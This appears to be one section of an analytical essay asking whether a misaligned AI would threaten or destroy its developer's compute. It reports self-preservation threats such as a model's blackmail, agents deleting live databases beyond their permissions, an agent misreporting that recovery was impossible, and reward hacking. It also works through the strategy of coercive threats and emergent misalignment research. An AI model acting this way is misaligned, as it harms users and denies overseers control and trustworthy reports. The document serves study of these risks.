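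### Threatening to destroy the compute

An AI that can damage a cluster might threaten to do so unless the developer meets a demand, such as canceling a retraining run or giving it internet access. If the threat works, the AI gets what it wants and the machines survive, so a threat can look better to the AI than seizing or wrecking them.

But making the threat reveals the AI. Until then, the developer may not know that its model has goals of its own, and afterwards it has every reason to cut off the model's access, check its backups and disconnect machines. Suppose that this lowers the AI's chance of wrecking the cluster from 50% to 10%. If a concession is worth 40 to the AI, N is 20 and R is 0, then for a chance c that the developer gives in:

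V(threaten) = 40c + (1 − c) × 0.1 × 20 = 2 + 38c

Destroying the cluster without warning is worth 10. The threat is better only if the developer is at least 21% likely to give in.

The developer also has to believe the AI would carry out the threat. If an AI wants to calculate the decimals of pi and the developer refuses its demand, wrecking the cluster would get it no more decimals, while backing down might persuade the developer to keep it running under closer watch. The AI has no reason to go through with the threat, and a developer that understands its goal will know this. The threat is most believable from an AI that would rather nobody had the machines than leave them with the developer, but such an AI might destroy the cluster anyway.

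An AI could try to make its threat more believable by arranging for the damage to happen automatically if someone stops it, but the developer might discover the arrangement first, or a fault might set it off. The arrangement also wouldn't give the developer a reason to trust the AI to leave the machines alone after a concession. If the AI can make the same demand next week, the developer gains very little by giving in. The developer might well pretend to agree and use the time to take away the AI's means of attack.

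Goldstein and Robinson suggest a response along these lines for AIs that misbehave to get themselves shut down. The developer could cut the AI's computing power until it is almost off. The AI would then have too little to continue the manipulation, but it would not get the full shutdown it wants, so it would gain less from misbehaving than from doing the work.

In the best-known threat by a current model, Claude threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair. This shows that a model can think of using a threat to keep itself running, but a secret is much better leverage than a cluster. The model could reveal the secret with one email, no backup could undo that, and the model doesn't need the supervisor's reputation to run.

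### When only the near future matters

A cluster is valuable to most AIs because they can keep using it. An AI that cares only about the next hour gains no more from a year's use of 400,000 chips than from an hour's use, so it loses very little by destroying them.

That doesn't yet give it a reason to destroy them, because most of the benefits of denial also lie in the future. A developer may need months to build an opposed successor, and an AI that cares only about the next hour doesn't care what that successor will do. Shortening the AI's horizon therefore lowers both N − R and H − R, and N − R often falls faster because stolen chips can be useful within minutes. At the extreme, both sides of the inequality are close to zero, and the AI's choice depends on whatever brings an immediate benefit.

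Destruction sometimes serves an AI's goals better than takeover. Salib reports a case in which designers trained AIs to play a video game and penalised them for dying. The AIs found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game when they were about to lose. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a crash 0, a player with a 5% chance of winning can expect 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 from playing on, so a crash is much better. The player doesn't need to plan beyond the current game, and it doesn't matter to the player that nobody can play the next one.

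Short horizons do help the developer. Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility for every hour it runs, and interfering would lower its chance of being shut down by 50 percentage points. It will give up as many as 5 units to interfere if it cares about the next 10 hours, and as many as 500 if it cares about the next 1,000. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that goals with a deadline, such as making a thousand paper clips before a certain date, may also give an AI less reason to keep gathering resources, though an AI unsure of the date might keep gathering them anyway.

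Present-day agents come closer to meeting this condition than any of the others for preferring destruction. METR found little sign that agents have goals beyond the current task, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to disable their own target programs so that other agents could learn about the scorer. An agent with ten minutes left has the same kind of reason to crash a test server if a crash counts as a pass, even if another team needs the server in the morning.

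## Damage done without a strategy

The instrumental case is about AIs that weigh their options. Agents can also cause damage that their plans don't require, as OpenAI's agents did when their traffic brought down the package store they were using. If an AI wiped its developer's cluster, this would count against the instrumental case only if the AI did so deliberately, for its own ends. It might instead have made a mistake, acted out a role or followed someone's orders.

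### Mistakes by coding agents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a freeze, so the agent was supposed to leave the live system alone. But it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

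When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. But a model's account of its own mistake may not describe what caused it. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he then recovered the data by hand. He thought the agent had either made this up or not known about the recovery options.

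Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and treated it as a fault in the platform. The agent was doing development work and should never have been able to reach live data. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund.

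The facts of an incident at Amazon in December 2025 are in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided that the best approach was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

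Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the interruption was brief and affected, in a single region, one service that helps customers track their cloud spending. Its storage and database services kept running. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

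Both accounts could be partly right. Overly broad permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible way to fix a test environment, because nobody depends on it. On a live system, the same plan might still get the engineers what they asked for while leaving every customer who needed the service that day without it.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of customers arriving to collect their cars.

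The agent was supposed to be working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single deletion removed both. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, later recovered all the data.

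Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token that covered PocketOS's whole account, far more access than the work required. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. In Abdelwahab's view, it decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

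Newer models make similar mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it mistook for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, reports a case inside the company. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model did this in a way that also ended every similar evaluation that other users were running. Evaluations are part of the research pipeline, so this was a small instance of the destruction that, according to the instrumental case, an AI would avoid.

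None of these agents seems to have preferred a wrecked system to a working one. An agent can care about live data and still delete it if it is too confident that it is looking at a test copy. Suppose an agent gains 1 from deleting a test database, because this saves an hour of work, and loses 1,000 from deleting a live one. It benefits from deleting a database, on average, only if the chance that the database is live is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 will go ahead, and if the true chance is 1 in 100, it will do a lot of damage.

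An agent that cares only about finishing its task has no such threshold. If losing the live data doesn't interfere with the task, it will delete the database even when it knows what it is deleting. This can look the same as an honest mistake, but only the overconfident agent would stop if someone told it the database was live.

### Emergent misalignment

A model can also behave destructively because of the character it has taken on, and this can require little training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, it gave malicious answers. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

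Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. A second model graded GPT-4o's answers to 44 questions after fine-tuning, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Bad advice in any of the eight areas caused broad misalignment, while good advice didn't. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

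In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o's list starts with freelance work and selling valuables. The list from a version trained on bad car maintenance advice starts with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini. The model received only a score for its own answers, which was higher when they were wrong, and never saw bad answers written by someone else. Because so little information was enough, they suspect that the training draws on an idea of bad behaviour that the model already has.

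To find this idea inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. From 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that had the most control over misalignment. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behavior. Some of the misaligned versions of o3-mini also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

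Later work supports and extends this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Strengthening a single persona feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features weaken during the harmful training, and that strengthening them again can realign the model. So the model may be losing its usual character as well as taking on a worse one.

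A model in this state can do damage without having a lasting goal. It gains nothing by advising someone to rob a bank, and is only suggesting what a bad character would suggest. Similarly, an agent with administrator rights might wipe a server, even the one it runs on, because a vengeful machine in a story would do that next. It doesn't have to compare the value of a working cluster with that of a wrecked one.

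The character can also be easy to remove. OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. The model then gave no misaligned answers in the tests. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. A model pursuing a single goal would probably be more consistent, unless it misbehaved only when that served the goal.

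However, a character can have goals, and fictional villains often want to rule the world rather than destroy it. A model that played such a character for long enough, with real tools, might make and carry out plans to take control. Its behaviour would then closely resemble what the instrumental case predicts, although the plans would come from the role. Emergent misalignment therefore makes purposeless destruction possible, but doesn't make it more likely than takeover.

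Ordinary training may not have such a strong effect. Most of the bad advice in these experiments was synthetic, and the researchers graded the models' writing rather than their actions on a company's servers. When Wang and colleagues trained models on advice written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks didn't cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. That result is more worrying for an AI developer, because its agents do a lot of real coding and their training sometimes rewards them for getting around rules.

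### Orders from people

An employee or an outside attacker could tell an AI to wreck a cluster. H, N and R should then measure how much each outcome is worth to that person, because the AI is only the means. An administrator who has just lost his job can't keep the machines, so holding them is worth almost nothing to him, but he may get a lot of satisfaction from seeing them fail. A rival company or a hostile government may also want a developer to lose its compute, even if the rival or government has no prospect of using it.

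The employee has the easier task, because the agent will often have the employee's permissions, and an order to destroy a project can look like an order to tidy it up. An outsider first has to steal an account or trick an agent that already has access. In prompt injection, for example, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

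Whether an AI obeys or refuses an order to wipe its developer's cluster reveals very little about its own goals. A model that respects its developer's wishes would refuse, but so would a misaligned model that needed the cluster for itself.

Developers say their newer models are harder to misuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside company's test of resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles harmful requests to agents more safely. Both companies are describing their own products, though, and an attacker can choose a different model. Anyone with enough compute can fine-tune the many models with freely available weights to stop refusing. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions for research that refuse very little, such as the versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that Wang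 and colleagues used. An employee with access to one would have much less trouble getting it to obey.

### Whether greater capability helps

A more capable agent should be better at telling a live database from a test copy and at foreseeing what a command will do. Developers also work directly on reducing accidental damage. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex lists data-destructive actions as a specific risk of coding agents, and for GPT-5.5 OpenAI describes a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids accidental destruction.

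Some of the reported reductions in destructive actions are large. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the model's rate of destructive actions as 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively, and an early version of Mythos Preview ended everyone's evaluations.

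A lower error rate doesn't guarantee less damage, because

expected damage = number of risky actions × chance of error × average loss per error

A fall from 25% to 0.8% cuts the chance of error by a factor of about 31. If a company responds by giving its agents ten times as much work and access to systems ten times as valuable, those two changes together multiply the expected damage by 100, so it more than triples overall. Companies have good reasons to do this, since an agent that rarely makes mistakes is worth trusting with more. The Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers who used it and didn't need a second person's approval.

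Better planning also protects only what matters to the agent's goals. An agent that needs a server to finish its task will take more care of that server as it gets better at planning. But the customers who lost Amazon's service for 13 hours were irrelevant to Kiro's task, so a better planner with the same narrow goal might have deleted the environment just as readily. Preventing this kind of damage depends more on whether training has taught the agent to care about other people's systems than on how well it plans.

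Greater capability probably does even less to prevent damage when a model is playing a destructive role or following human orders. A more capable model can play a villain more competently, and if it follows a saboteur's orders, it can do more of the sabotage itself. It may also be better at recognising a malicious request, but that helps only if its training has taught it to refuse.

Accidents seem most likely to become rarer per task, while the worst ones become more serious. Companies can limit the damage without a better model. Railway's 48-hour delay reduces the loss from each mistake, and a second person's review can catch some mistakes before they happen. Both measures would also make it harder for an AI to destroy a cluster on purpose.

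News reports can't show whether this prediction is right, because they leave out the tasks that went well and companies dispute the causes of failures. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a Swedish newspaper whose sources blame an AI agent for deleting a finished season, while the broadcaster TV4 blames "the human factor". Fortune (2026) describes an internal Amazon document that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Amazon removed the reference before the staff meeting about the document. The company replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI hadn't caused it.

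Developers could provide better evidence from their own logs. For each model, they could publish the number of destructive actions per million tasks, the permissions the agent had, and how much of the loss they could reverse. If the rate fell with each new model but the total loss kept growing, wider permissions would be a likely cause.

An experiment could separate planning ability from concern for others. Researchers could give several generations of models the same repair job, in which the quickest solution deletes a database. In half the runs, the agent would need the database later to finish the job, and in the rest, only another team would need it. If newer models spared the database only when they needed it themselves, their planning would have improved but not their concern for others.

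After a real incident, investigators could similarly rerun the agent in a copy of the system and change one thing at a time. If it stops deleting when they tell it the data is live, the original deletion was probably a mistake. If it stops when they weaken its toxic persona feature, it was probably playing a role. If it stops when they remove a particular instruction, they should find out who wrote it. An agent that still wiped the same machines after all these changes would be much more likely to have wanted them gone.
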